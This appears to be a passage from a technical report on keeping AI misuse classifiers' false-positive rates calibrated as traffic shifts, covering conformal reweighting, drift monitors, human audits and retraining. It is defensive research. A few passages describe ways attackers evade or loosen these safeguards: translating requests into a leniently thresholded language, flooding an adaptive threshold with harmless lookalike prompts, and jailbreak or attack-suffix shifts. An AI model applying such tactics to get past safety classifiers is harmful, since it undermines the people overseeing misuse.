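Software has to assign prompts to groups, and it will misfile some. Suppose it puts 5% of benign biology prompts in the "general" group, where the lower threshold flags 5% of those misfiled prompts. If the provider sets that threshold to flag 0.1% of the group's benign prompts when biology is 2% of benign traffic, the group's false-positive rate rises to about 0.12% when biology reaches 10%. The calibration sample already included misfiled prompts, so the rate rises only because their share grows. Even sorting this imprecise would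 remove most of the drift in this example.

Changes inside a group are harder to handle. A threshold set for chemistry prompts would fail if the chemists using the system became more expert, because classifiers can flag hard chemistry questions far more often than easy ones. Dividing prompts into finer groups would help, but each group needs its own sample.

A new language or product has no calibration sample. The provider could temporarily give it the highest threshold of any existing group, which would usually keep false positives down but let more misuse through. The provider could replace this threshold after collecting enough benign prompts. The Neyman–Pearson rule requires at least 2,995 of them for a 0.1% ceiling.

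Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds. If benign prompts in one language score high, that language gets a high threshold, and an attacker can translate a request into it to try to avoid being flagged. The provider therefore has to check each group's detection rate as well as its false-positive rate.

### When equal rates catch less misuse

Equal false-positive rates keep the overall rate stable, but they need not catch the most misuse. Let b_g and m_g be group g's shares of benign prompts and of misuse, and let D_g(F) be the detection rate in that group at a false-positive rate of F. The provider wants the largest possible total of m_g × D_g(F_g), while the total of b_g × F_g stays at α. At the best division of the false-positive budget,

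m_g × D_g′(F_g) / b_g

has the same value in every group, where D_g′ is the extra detection per unit of extra false positives. In other words, one more false flag should catch the same additional amount of misuse wherever the provider spends it. If some group offered a better return, moving false flags there would catch more misuse at the same overall rate.

In the following invented example, biology makes up 10% of benign prompts and half of all misuse:

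| Group | FPR, equal rates | Detection | FPR, unequal rates | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.1% | 40% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Everything else | 0.1% | 80% | 0.056% | 78% |
| Overall | 0.1% | 60% | 0.1% | 74% |

The unequal thresholds catch far more misuse with the same number of false flags, but they flag benign biology prompts nine times as often as other benign prompts. They also make the overall false-positive rate depend on the mix of prompts again. If biology doubles to 20% of benign traffic, the rate rises to 0.144%.

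If the classifier's score ranked prompts perfectly by how likely they are to be misuse, one threshold for all groups would work best, and equalising their false-positive rates could only lower detection. But real scores can be higher for reasons unrelated to harm. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity classifier gave posts in African American English a median score of about 0.05, compared with close to zero for posts in Standard American English. The false-positive rate was also higher for African American English at every threshold. Separate thresholds would be fairer and improve detection if toxic posts in African American English also score higher by a similar amount, but comparing false-positive rates alone can't show whether they do.

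### Training for equal score distributions

A developer can also train the classifier so that benign scores have the same distribution in every group, instead of correcting the thresholds. *CFARnet* does this for signal detectors. If scores without a target have the same distribution at every noise level, any given threshold produces the same false-alarm rate at all of them. A prompt classifier with this property could use one threshold for all topics and languages, and the provider wouldn't need software to sort live prompts into groups.

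The paper first considers detectors trained in the ordinary way, to minimise the average error over all noise levels. With enough data, such a detector's score approaches that of a classical test with a constant false-alarm rate, plus a term that depends only on the unknown noise level. The detector therefore ranks signals well at any one noise level but needs a different threshold at each level to keep its false-alarm rate constant. Removing the extra term makes the rate constant under a single threshold and, with enough data, does not reduce accuracy at a given noise level.

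To train a network towards this, *CFARnet* adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × (differences between benign score distributions)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for more equal rates. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure each difference between two groups' score distributions. The squared MMD is the average similarity of two scores from the first group, plus the same average for the second group, minus twice the average similarity of scores from different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

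In simulations, networks trained without the penalty were accurate, but their false-alarm rates varied widely across different kinds of noise. With the penalty, the rates were nearly constant. In noise of unknown correlation, the penalised network was slightly less accurate at any one setting, but it detected the most targets when the false-alarm rate had to stay below 1% at every setting. The unpenalised network needed a threshold high enough for its worst setting, which made it miss more targets at all the others.

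Developers have used the same penalty to make classifiers fairer. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019) applies it to the scores of negative examples in two groups. The paper also reports that giving more weight to a different penalty, based on correlation, narrowed the gap between the groups' false-positive rates but lowered accuracy. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a version for many groups, which may overlap. This version compares each group with an average distribution.

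At the low false-positive rates at which misuse classifiers operate, the penalty responds mostly to differences in ordinary scores rather than in the high scores that cause false positives. The toy classifier from the previous section scores 99.9% of benign prompts at 0.10 and the rest at 0.90. With the similarity measure from *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, moving one group's ordinary scores from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a squared MMD of about 0.44, although it doesn't change the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5. Raising that group's share of high scores from 0.1% to 1% multiplies its false-positive rate by ten, but gives a squared MMD of about 0.00016, which is about 1/2,700 as large.

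*CFARnet* acknowledges that low false-alarm rates are still difficult and require large batches of training examples. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch with 1,000 benign prompts from each group contains about one prompt per group above the threshold. The method also assumes that developers can generate data at any noise level. For prompts, they can equalise false-positive rates only across the groups they thought of during training, so a classifier with equal rates on 20 topics may still have a different rate on a 21st.

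### Reweighting the old calibration sample

When only the mix has changed, a provider can keep the classifier and a single threshold and change how much each old prompt counts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example x the weight

w(x) = probability of x under the new mix / probability of x under the old mix

The conformal p-value of a new prompt then becomes

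p-value = (w(new prompt) + total weight of old prompts scoring at least as high) / (w(new prompt) + total weight of all old prompts)

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the weights are correct, flagging prompts with p-values of at most 0.1% keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.1% under the new mix, averaged over possible calibration samples.

For example, suppose a sample of 64,000 benign prompts contains 1,280 about biology, or 2%. If biology grows to 10%, each biology prompt gets a weight of 10/2 = 5, and every other prompt gets 90/98, or about 0.92. At the rates in the earlier example, 32 biology prompts and about 31 others score above the old threshold. Their weights add up to about 189 out of 64,000, or 0.30%, which matches the tripled false-positive rate in that example. The provider raises the threshold until the weights of the prompts above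 it add up to 64, or 0.10%.

Weighting by group requires only the new share of each group, which the provider can estimate from unlabelled traffic when misuse is rare. A business customer could also report how many of its prompts are in each language or topic without revealing the prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hospital wants predictions for its patients but shares only a summary of one sensitive characteristic. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a guarantee for weighting by group if no group is so rare that the calibration sample might miss it.

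#### The price in sample size

A few heavily weighted prompts can have a large influence on the threshold, so a weighted sample is less informative than an ordinary one of the same size. A common estimate of its effective size is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

This gives about 48,000 for the biology example, a loss of only a quarter. But that estimate covers the whole sample, while the threshold depends on the few highest scores. Most of the weight among those scores comes from biology prompts, which count five times each. If biology prompts still provide 85% of the weight at the raised threshold, the false-positive rate is uncertain by about ±52%, the same as with an unweighted sample of about 14,600.

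Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the error can depend on how different the two mixes are overall and on the average weight in the most heavily weighted part of the new traffic, rather than on the single largest weight. That part's share of the traffic equals the target error rate, so for a prediction method with a 10% target, the average covers a tenth of the traffic. At 0.1%, it covers only a thousandth, so it can still be close to the largest weight.

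The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the old. If the calibration sample contains no Korean prompts, no choice of weights can make it represent them. Having only a few is also a problem. Suppose 5 of 64,000 calibration prompts are Korean and Korean grows to 5% of traffic. Each Korean prompt then has a weight of 640. Because the p-value formula includes the new prompt's own weight, a new Korean prompt can't have a p-value lower than about 1%. With a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system would never flag a Korean prompt, however high its score.

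#### Estimating the weights

When the groups aren't known, Tibshirani and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones. If this classifier gives an example a probability p of being new, the example's weight is p/(1 − p). This doesn't require labeling prompts as benign or misuse.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. The prediction intervals were meant to miss the true value 10% of the time. After a change in the mix of inputs, ordinary intervals missed it 17.8% of the time. Weighting reduced this to 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with estimated ones, averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data.

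This test was easier than one on prompts would be. It had five variables instead of thousands, and its target error rate was 10% instead of 0.1%. Even so, one of the two estimation methods sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which produces an infinite weight. The researchers avoided this by keeping all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

Weighting assumes covariate shift, which here means that the mix of prompts changes but a given prompt is as likely to be benign as before. A surge in misuse breaks this assumption. If the provider compares a benign calibration sample with unlabelled live traffic, and half the live prompts of some kind are misuse, the old benign prompts of that kind get about twice the weight they should. A wave of cyberattack requests could therefore raise the threshold by giving old benign security prompts too much weight. But the calculation doesn't use the scores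 of the misuse prompts, so with one weight per topic, the threshold can't go above the highest threshold any topic would need on its own.

### Monitoring the scores

A provider has to notice a change before correcting for it. Many monitors compare the distribution of recent scores with that of an earlier reference sample. One measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of reference scores are below 0.2 but only 45% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.25.

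Someone who runs an ordinary statistical test after every prompt will eventually get a false alarm, even if each test has only a small chance of one. Betting tests avoid this, and *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) traces their recent popularity to work by Shafer in 2021. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new score before it arrives. One version multiplies the stake by

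1 + λ × (score − reference mean)

where λ depends only on earlier scores. If the mean hasn't changed, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so by mistake, however long it runs.

A KS test can also remain valid when someone checks the KS statistic after every observation. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) gives an alarm threshold for this use, which shrinks a little more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of observations.

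#### Why a score change is not an FPR change

A change in the score distribution need not change the false-positive rate, and the false-positive rate can change while the distribution hardly moves. The toy classifier, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, shows both:

| What changes | KS statistic | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign scores move from 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
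| The share of benign prompts scoring 0.90 grows from 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Misuse scoring 0.90 grows from nothing to 1% of traffic | 0.010 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misuse scoring 0.90 falls from 0.09% of traffic to nothing, and benign prompts take its place | 0 | 0.1% | 0.19% |

The first change would trigger almost any monitor but needs no correction, while the second multiplies the false-positive rate by ten and would go undetected in a short window. In 100 unchanged scores, chance alone can produce a KS statistic of about 0.14. Even a single test at the usual 5% level needs nearly 23,000 prompts before a gap of 0.009 is statistically significant.

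Counting flags is much faster here. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system flags about one in 1,000 benign prompts, and at 1% it flags about ten. An alarm set at five flags per 1,000 prompts would go off by chance 0.4% of the time and would catch the tenfold rise 97% of the time. But the count would rise just as much in the third row, where the false-positive rate is unchanged. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies this kind of change, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. A provider that knew it faced such a change could keep the same threshold.

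In the fourth row, the overall score distribution is identical before and after, so no monitor that uses only scores could detect the rise in false positives.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) monitors a measure of harm, such as the error rate, instead of the data distribution, but this requires labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan Chase, replaces the true errors with a second model's estimates of them. It adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates and reports good control of false alarms on several real datasets. For misuse classifiers, the second model would have to recognise the classifier's false positives and keep recognising them when topics change. If both models mistake a new kind of benign security question for an attack, the estimated error rate will not rise.

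### Leong's test on safety classifiers

Leong tested both monitoring and reweighting on four safety classifiers. Two of them, a version of DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 86 million parameters each. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters. The main experiment tested each classifier on five kinds of shift, with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs in all.

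Each run scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor took the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference and used the KS statistic to compare them with an equally large window of recent scores. Leong set each alarm threshold from 50 streams without a shift. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and the same monitor raised no alarm on a separate stream without a shift. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded.

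The other 106 runs were all false alarms of some kind, because the monitor eventually sounded in every run with a shift. It sounded too early in 68 of them and on the unshifted stream in 45, with seven runs in both groups. With a window of 100, successful detections took 39.7 prompts on average, compared with 45.6 for a window of 200. The average delay over both window sizes depended on the classifier and the shift:

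| Shifted prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long multi-turn texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Published jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Harmful prompts with attack suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The shifted prompts in these results were mostly harmful, so the monitor responded to a sudden switch from harmless to harmful traffic, not to benign drift. Leong also did not measure whether any classifier's false-positive rate changed. Some of the differences came from how the data were made. For example, 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals by the model that was meant to do the rewriting.

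The long multi-turn texts happen to be the closest example of benign drift, because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless introductory text in 200 of the 300. The monitor still raised an alarm after 24.5 to 47.2 prompts on average. It evidently reacts to harmless changes in format too, as the first row of the toy example suggests.

#### False alarms and small changes

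The monitor raised a false alarm on 2.0% of streams of 500 harmless prompts for Text-Moderation and 9.5% for DeBERTa, with the other two classifiers in between. A product that receives 10,000 prompts a day gets 20 such streams, so at these rates it would have a false alarm every two or three days with Text-Moderation and about two a day with DeBERTa. The true rates could be higher, because some prompts appeared both in the streams used to set the thresholds and in those used to test them.

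On the mixture of harmless prompts described earlier, false alarms for DeBERTa were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor. Leong had removed every prompt that scored above 0.5 from this mixture, so the changes the monitor reported could not have produced any false positives at a threshold of 0.5.

Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation with a window of 100, shifted prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the KS monitor reliably detected them. Biology's growth from 2% to 10% changes only 8% of the mix, and benign biology prompts probably differ less from other prompts than harmful ones do. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, detected changes of 4%. But on the mixture of harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and barely changed in another. Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

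The betting test detected the shift in all 120 runs Leong tried it in, but it was no faster than the KS monitor. When both used the same 500 reference scores, the KS monitor took 27.5 prompts on average to detect the shift and the betting test took 35.7. The betting test's guarantee requires the true mean of the reference scores. In simulated streams of 500 prompts, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true mean and up to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores.

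#### Why the weights collapsed

Leong also tried to correct the classifiers' decisions after an alarm, using estimated weights. A conformal layer gave each prompt a set of possible labels that was meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that the classifiers use to represent a text. Leong kept all weights between 0.1 and 10.

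On paraphrased harmful prompts, the sets contained the true label this often:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

For three of the four classifiers, all 300 calibration prompts received the minimum weight of 0.1. With so many numbers per prompt and only a few hundred prompts, the regression separated old from new perfectly and gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new. Because the weights were equal, the old prompts that most resembled the new ones had no extra influence. The effective sample size was then 300, the highest possible value, which a provider could mistake for a sign that the mix had barely changed. The small gains in the table came at least partly from the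 new prompt's own weight, which Leong fixed at 1. This was ten times the weight of each calibration prompt, and it moved the cutoff from the 90.3rd to the 93.0th percentile of the calibration scores.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before the regression prevented the collapse. On published jailbreaks, it raised the share of correct sets from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both classifiers at 128. Leong did not repeat the measurement for Text-Moderation or for other kinds of shift.

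Testing the regression on held-out prompts can reveal overfitting, which is part of the problem. When Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random and trained the regression to tell the halves apart, it was right on 94% of its training prompts for Text-Moderation but did barely better than guessing on held-out ones. A perfect score on held-out prompts would be a different warning sign, that the old and new traffic hardly overlap.

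The recovered percentages measure how often the system kept "harmful" as a possible label for a harmful prompt, so they are not false-positive rates either. All the calibration prompts were harmless, and all the shifted ones counted as harmful. This change in labels also violates the assumption of covariate shift, and Leong describes the method as a heuristic without a guarantee.

Even where the weights worked, they left little effective data for a low target false-positive rate. For Llama Guard 3 with 32 dimensions, the 300 calibration prompts had an effective sample size of about 20. If the same proportion held in a larger sample, a provider would need nearly a million old benign prompts to match an unweighted sample of 64,000.

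## Correcting the threshold with labels from live traffic

A provider can't always tell from scores alone whether it is wrongly flagging more people, because benign prompts can replace misuse among the high scores. A person reading the flagged prompts would see that more of them were harmless.

### Which prompts to label

When misuse is rare, nearly all prompts are benign, so the provider can estimate the false-positive rate by dividing the number of flagged benign prompts by the total number of prompts. It needs labels only for the flagged prompts. In the earlier example of a million prompts with a base rate of 0.01%, reviewers would read the 1,090 flagged prompts and find that 1,000 are benign, which gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0.1%.

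Reviewers don't have to read every flagged prompt. The provider knows how many prompts it flagged, so it only needs to estimate what share of them is benign. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 1,090 flagged prompts and find 92 benign, the estimated share is 92%, give or take about 5 points. At a base rate of 0.1%, where only about 53% of flagged prompts are benign, 100 labels give a relative error of about ±19% in that share.

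These labels also give the false-positive rate at any higher threshold, because the current threshold already flags every prompt that a higher one would. They give no information about prompts that score below the current threshold. Theorists call this one-sided feedback, or apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with a learner who judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. It lists spam filtering and the classification of network traffic as practical cases.

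One remedy is to label a random sample of the prompts that would otherwise go unlabeled. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes an algorithm from 2000 by Helmbold and colleagues that would request each of these extra labels with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes and t the number of labels collected so far. After 10,000 labels and three mistakes, the probability is 2%. At that rate, a provider with a million unlabeled prompts would still need about 20,000 extra labels, so a misuse classifier needs a more selective audit.

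### Auditing the prompts that pass

A provider can review some kinds of prompt more often than others if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it reviews prompt i with probability π_i. Each reviewed prompt then counts 1/π_i times:

estimated false positives at threshold t = sum of 1/π_i over reviewed benign prompts scoring above t

Inverse-probability weighting divides each reviewed prompt's count by its probability of being reviewed. A prompt with a 20% chance of review counts five times if a reviewer reads it and zero times otherwise, so on average it counts once. The provider has to record each probability when it draws the sample, and every prompt it wants to learn about must have some chance of review.

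Here is a possible audit of the same million prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Share reviewed | Benign found | Misuse found | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 100% | 1,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 20% | 199 | 1 | 5 |
| All others | 997,910 | 0.1% | 998 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to flag the middle group as well would add about 995 false positives and double the false-positive rate to 0.2%. It would also catch about five more misuse prompts, but that estimate is based on finding only one and could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

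Even without labels, the provider knows that the lower threshold can add at most 1,000 false positives. It needs the audit to find out how many of the newly flagged prompts are misuse, which matters most when misuse is common just below the threshold.

The last row is much less informative. If the reviewers had found one misuse prompt there, it would have counted as 1,000, ten times all the misuse in the example. Reading more prompts improves the estimate only slowly. An audit of 30,000 unflagged prompts that finds no misuse shows, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.01% of unflagged prompts are misuse. The classifier could still be missing up to about 100 misuse prompts per million, more than the 90 it catches. Biswas found that missed attacks scored far below the threshold, so concentrating the audit near it is unlikely to help.

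### How long an alarm takes

A likelihood-ratio test can check whether the false-positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2% by comparing how probable the observed flags are at each rate. Every confirmed false positive doubles the ratio, and every benign prompt that passes multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, which is slightly less than 1. The test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000. If the rate is still 0.1%, the chance that this ever happens is at most one in 1,000.

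At a rate of 0.2%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.00039

per benign prompt. It has to reach ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which takes about 18,000 prompts. Only about 36 of these are flagged, so the delay comes from waiting for traffic and not from the work of labelling. The same calculation for other increases, each with a test designed for it, gives:

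| New false-positive rate | Benign prompts before the alarm | False positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 240,000 | 300 |
| 0.15% | 64,000 | 96 |
| 0.2% | 18,000 | 36 |
| 1% | 500 | 5 |

A product with 10,000 prompts a day would detect a doubling in just under two days. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied receives 18,000 requests in about a minute and a half, so reviewing the requests there would take longer than receiving them.

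These delays assume that the test starts when the rate rises. If it had already been running for 100,000 prompts at 0.1%, the ratio would be so small that the alarm would take about 80,000 more prompts. The usual solution is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1, which turns the test into a form of CUSUM. The provider then loses the one-in-1,000 guarantee, but at these settings false alarms would be more than three million benign prompts apart on average.

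The likelihood-ratio test also requires the provider to specify both rates in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* avoids this. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate from an old labelled sample and a lower bound from live labels, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound remains valid however often the provider checks it, and one version allows the data to keep changing. In one experiment with a handwritten-digit classifier and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, moving the digit within the image was the only one of the three distortions shown that consistently triggered the alarm. It caused the most errors, although it arguably looked the least harmful to the human eye.

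Adapting the method to false-positive rates near 0.1% would take far more data than those experiments used. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 labelled examples, the old error rate was still uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points, which is 25 times a 0.1% target.

Later papers propose ways to shorten the delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method has a shorter expected delay when the shift raises the error rate more, as in the table. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a statistical method that uses a model to guess the missing labels and a smaller number of true labels to correct the bias in those guesses. A language model could label every flagged prompt while people check a sample.

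### Moving the threshold after every prompt

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a provider can adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for prediction sets that also works for false positives. The provider keeps its old calibration sample and reads the threshold from it at a level a, meaning that a share a of the sample's scores lie above the threshold. After each benign prompt, it updates the level:

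new a = old a + γ(α − e)

Here α is the target rate, γ is the step size, and e is 1 if the system flagged the prompt and 0 otherwise. A false positive lowers the level, which raises the threshold, and each benign prompt that passes lowers the threshold slightly.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T benign prompts,

final a = first a + γ(Tα − number of false positives)

and therefore

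realised rate − α = (first a − final a) / (γT)

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the system flags nothing, so the next update moves the level up. Above 1, it flags everything, so the next update moves it down. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the realised rate differs from the target by at most

(max(first a, 1 − first a) + γ) / (γT)

The bound holds however the prompts change. With a step of 0.01 and a first level of 0.1%, it falls to 0.1 percentage points after about 100,000 benign prompts. For a target of 0.1%, the average false-positive rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.2%.

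The average false-positive rate can match the target even though the threshold is almost never correct. With a step of 0.01 and a target of 0.1%, one false positive lowers the level by nearly 0.01, ten times the target. The level usually drops below zero, and the system flags nothing while it climbs back by 0.00001 per benign prompt. Even if the traffic still matched the calibration sample, the classifier would be off for about 60% of prompts, letting all misuse through. The rest of the time, it would flag benign prompts at about two and a half times the target rate.

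Gibbs and Candès used much smaller steps relative to their target, with γ = 0.005 and a target error rate of 10%. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive method kept the error rate close to the target over two-year periods for all of them. A method with a fixed level clearly failed to do so for four, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

A step of 0.0001 would be more reasonable for a false-positive target of 0.1%. If a change in traffic tripled the rate, the updates would remove almost two thirds of the excess within about 3,300 benign prompts. In steady traffic, the rate would still vary by about ±45% around its target. With this step, the worst-case bound on the error falls to 0.1 percentage points only after ten million prompts, but Gibbs and Candès show that the error is typically much smaller when the starting level is close to the right one.

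*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. A product with 10,000 prompts a day could have a false-positive rate of 0.4% for one week and zero for the next three. The monthly average would be exactly 0.1%, but the classifier could have interrupted 280 people in the first week and might have caught no misuse in the other three.

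The rule also gives attackers a way to raise the threshold. They can send harmless prompts that resemble misuse, and every time a reviewer correctly labels one as benign, the system becomes more lenient. Limiting how many updates one account can cause would make this harder.

### When only some labels arrive

The basic update requires knowing whether each prompt was a false positive. If reviewers read only a random quarter of the flagged prompts, the provider can count each confirmed false positive four times. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses the same correction for a robot that gets expert feedback only some of the time, dividing each step by the probability of receiving the label. This keeps the average update correct but makes each step larger. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also keeps a long-run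 guarantee when some labels are missing, and lets the provider include prior knowledge.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies labels that are not missing at random. The system sees the true label only if it is in the set of labels the system predicted. According to the paper, earlier work on such feedback assumed independent data from one unchanging source, and the paper drops this assumption.

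*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) describes a system that, for each input, either makes a prediction and never learns whether it was right, or asks for the label and makes no prediction. It chooses at random when to ask, and uses inverse-probability weights to estimate how well every possible threshold would have done. Over T inputs, it asks for labels on a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 1% for a million inputs.

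Skalse and colleagues tested their method on WildGuardMix, a set of safe and harmful prompts. A small classifier assigned each prompt to one of 14 categories, 13 of them harmful. Its accuracy was 79% on plainly worded prompts, the only kind it had trained on, and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. Their method used about 5% of the labels, while the method of Gibbs and Candès used all of them. When the two methods included the right category at similar rates, Gibbs and Candès's method produced smaller sets of categories, but Skalse and colleagues describe the difference as surprisingly small.

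A set of several categories is little use to a system that must either block a prompt or allow it, and the test did not measure false positives. The guarantee is also loose at the rates that matter here. With 32 candidate thresholds, as in that comparison, it still allows a shortfall of 4.7 percentage points after a million inputs. Reducing the shortfall to 0.1 points would take about 100 billion inputs.

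#### Human feedback with a guaranteed error rate

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) combines an audit with an adaptive threshold. The system detects unusual inputs, such as brain scans of diseases that a diagnostic model was not trained on. Experts review every input that the system flags as unusual and a random share of the rest. In the paper, a "false positive" is an unusual input that passes as normal, but for a misuse classifier this would be a missed attack.

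The system estimates this error rate with inverse-probability weights and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that sends the fewest inputs to experts while keeping the estimate plus the margin below a limit, here 5%. The margin is valid for all thresholds and times simultaneously. In the experiments, the system stayed within the limit only when it used the margin.

At first, the margin is so wide that no threshold qualifies, and experts have to review everything. In simulations, this phase lasted 1,770 inputs when 20% were unusual and 14,167 when 2.5% were, which is about 354 unusual inputs in both cases. If misuse makes up 0.01% of prompts, people would have to label about 3.5 million prompts to find 354 cases of misuse. The method is therefore much better suited to a narrow product where misuse is common than to a general chatbot.

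The proof assumes that the unusual inputs don't change. To handle changes, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent confirmed cases. With a shorter window of cases, the threshold adjusted faster but stayed further from the best one. They also tried restarting after detecting a change, which sends everything to the experts until the margin has shrunk.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the scoring model on the labels. Its formula weights the total number of unusual inputs as well as the number missed. For example, if experts confirm 90 caught inputs and find 2 missed ones in a 20% audit, which count as 10, the estimate is 10 missed out of 100, or 10%. Dividing the 10 by the 92 confirmed inputs would give 10.9%. After a change, the system exceeds its limit only while it adapts.

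### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining can restore detection that no change of threshold would recover. *JailbreaksOverTime*, published in April 2025, tested whether retraining can work without new human labels. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat, all dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day from a website where users voted on them, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number. These 3,000 prompts combined only 76 templates with different harmful requests.

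A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, retraining it every week with its own decisions about the past week's prompts as labels reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Weekly retraining with human labels for every prompt also reached 0.3%.

The comparison uses whatever threshold gives each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept that rate after each retraining. At that rate, each detector also flags only about 20 benign prompts.

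Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's. It did worse in several variations:

- With one week of human labels at the start instead of a month, the retrained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people labelled the new data.
- With the same short start and retraining every month, it missed 4.4%. Retraining every two months was no better than not retraining at all.
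- Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about gave slightly worse results than no retraining.
- When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the model, self-labelling made detection worse, although retraining with human labels improved it.

The retrained detector also missed most attacks unlike those it was trained on. Among prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught about 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG, two automated attack methods.

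Misuse can be much rarer in live traffic than in the dataset, which makes the classifier's own labels less reliable for retraining. One in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, almost every prompt the detector labels as a jailbreak is one. In the example with a base rate of 0.01%, 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged prompts are benign. A classifier retrained on its own labels would learn from 1,000 harmless prompts marked as misuse, and would probably flag similar prompts more confidently the next week. Reviewing all 1,090 flagged prompts before retraining would remove these errors.

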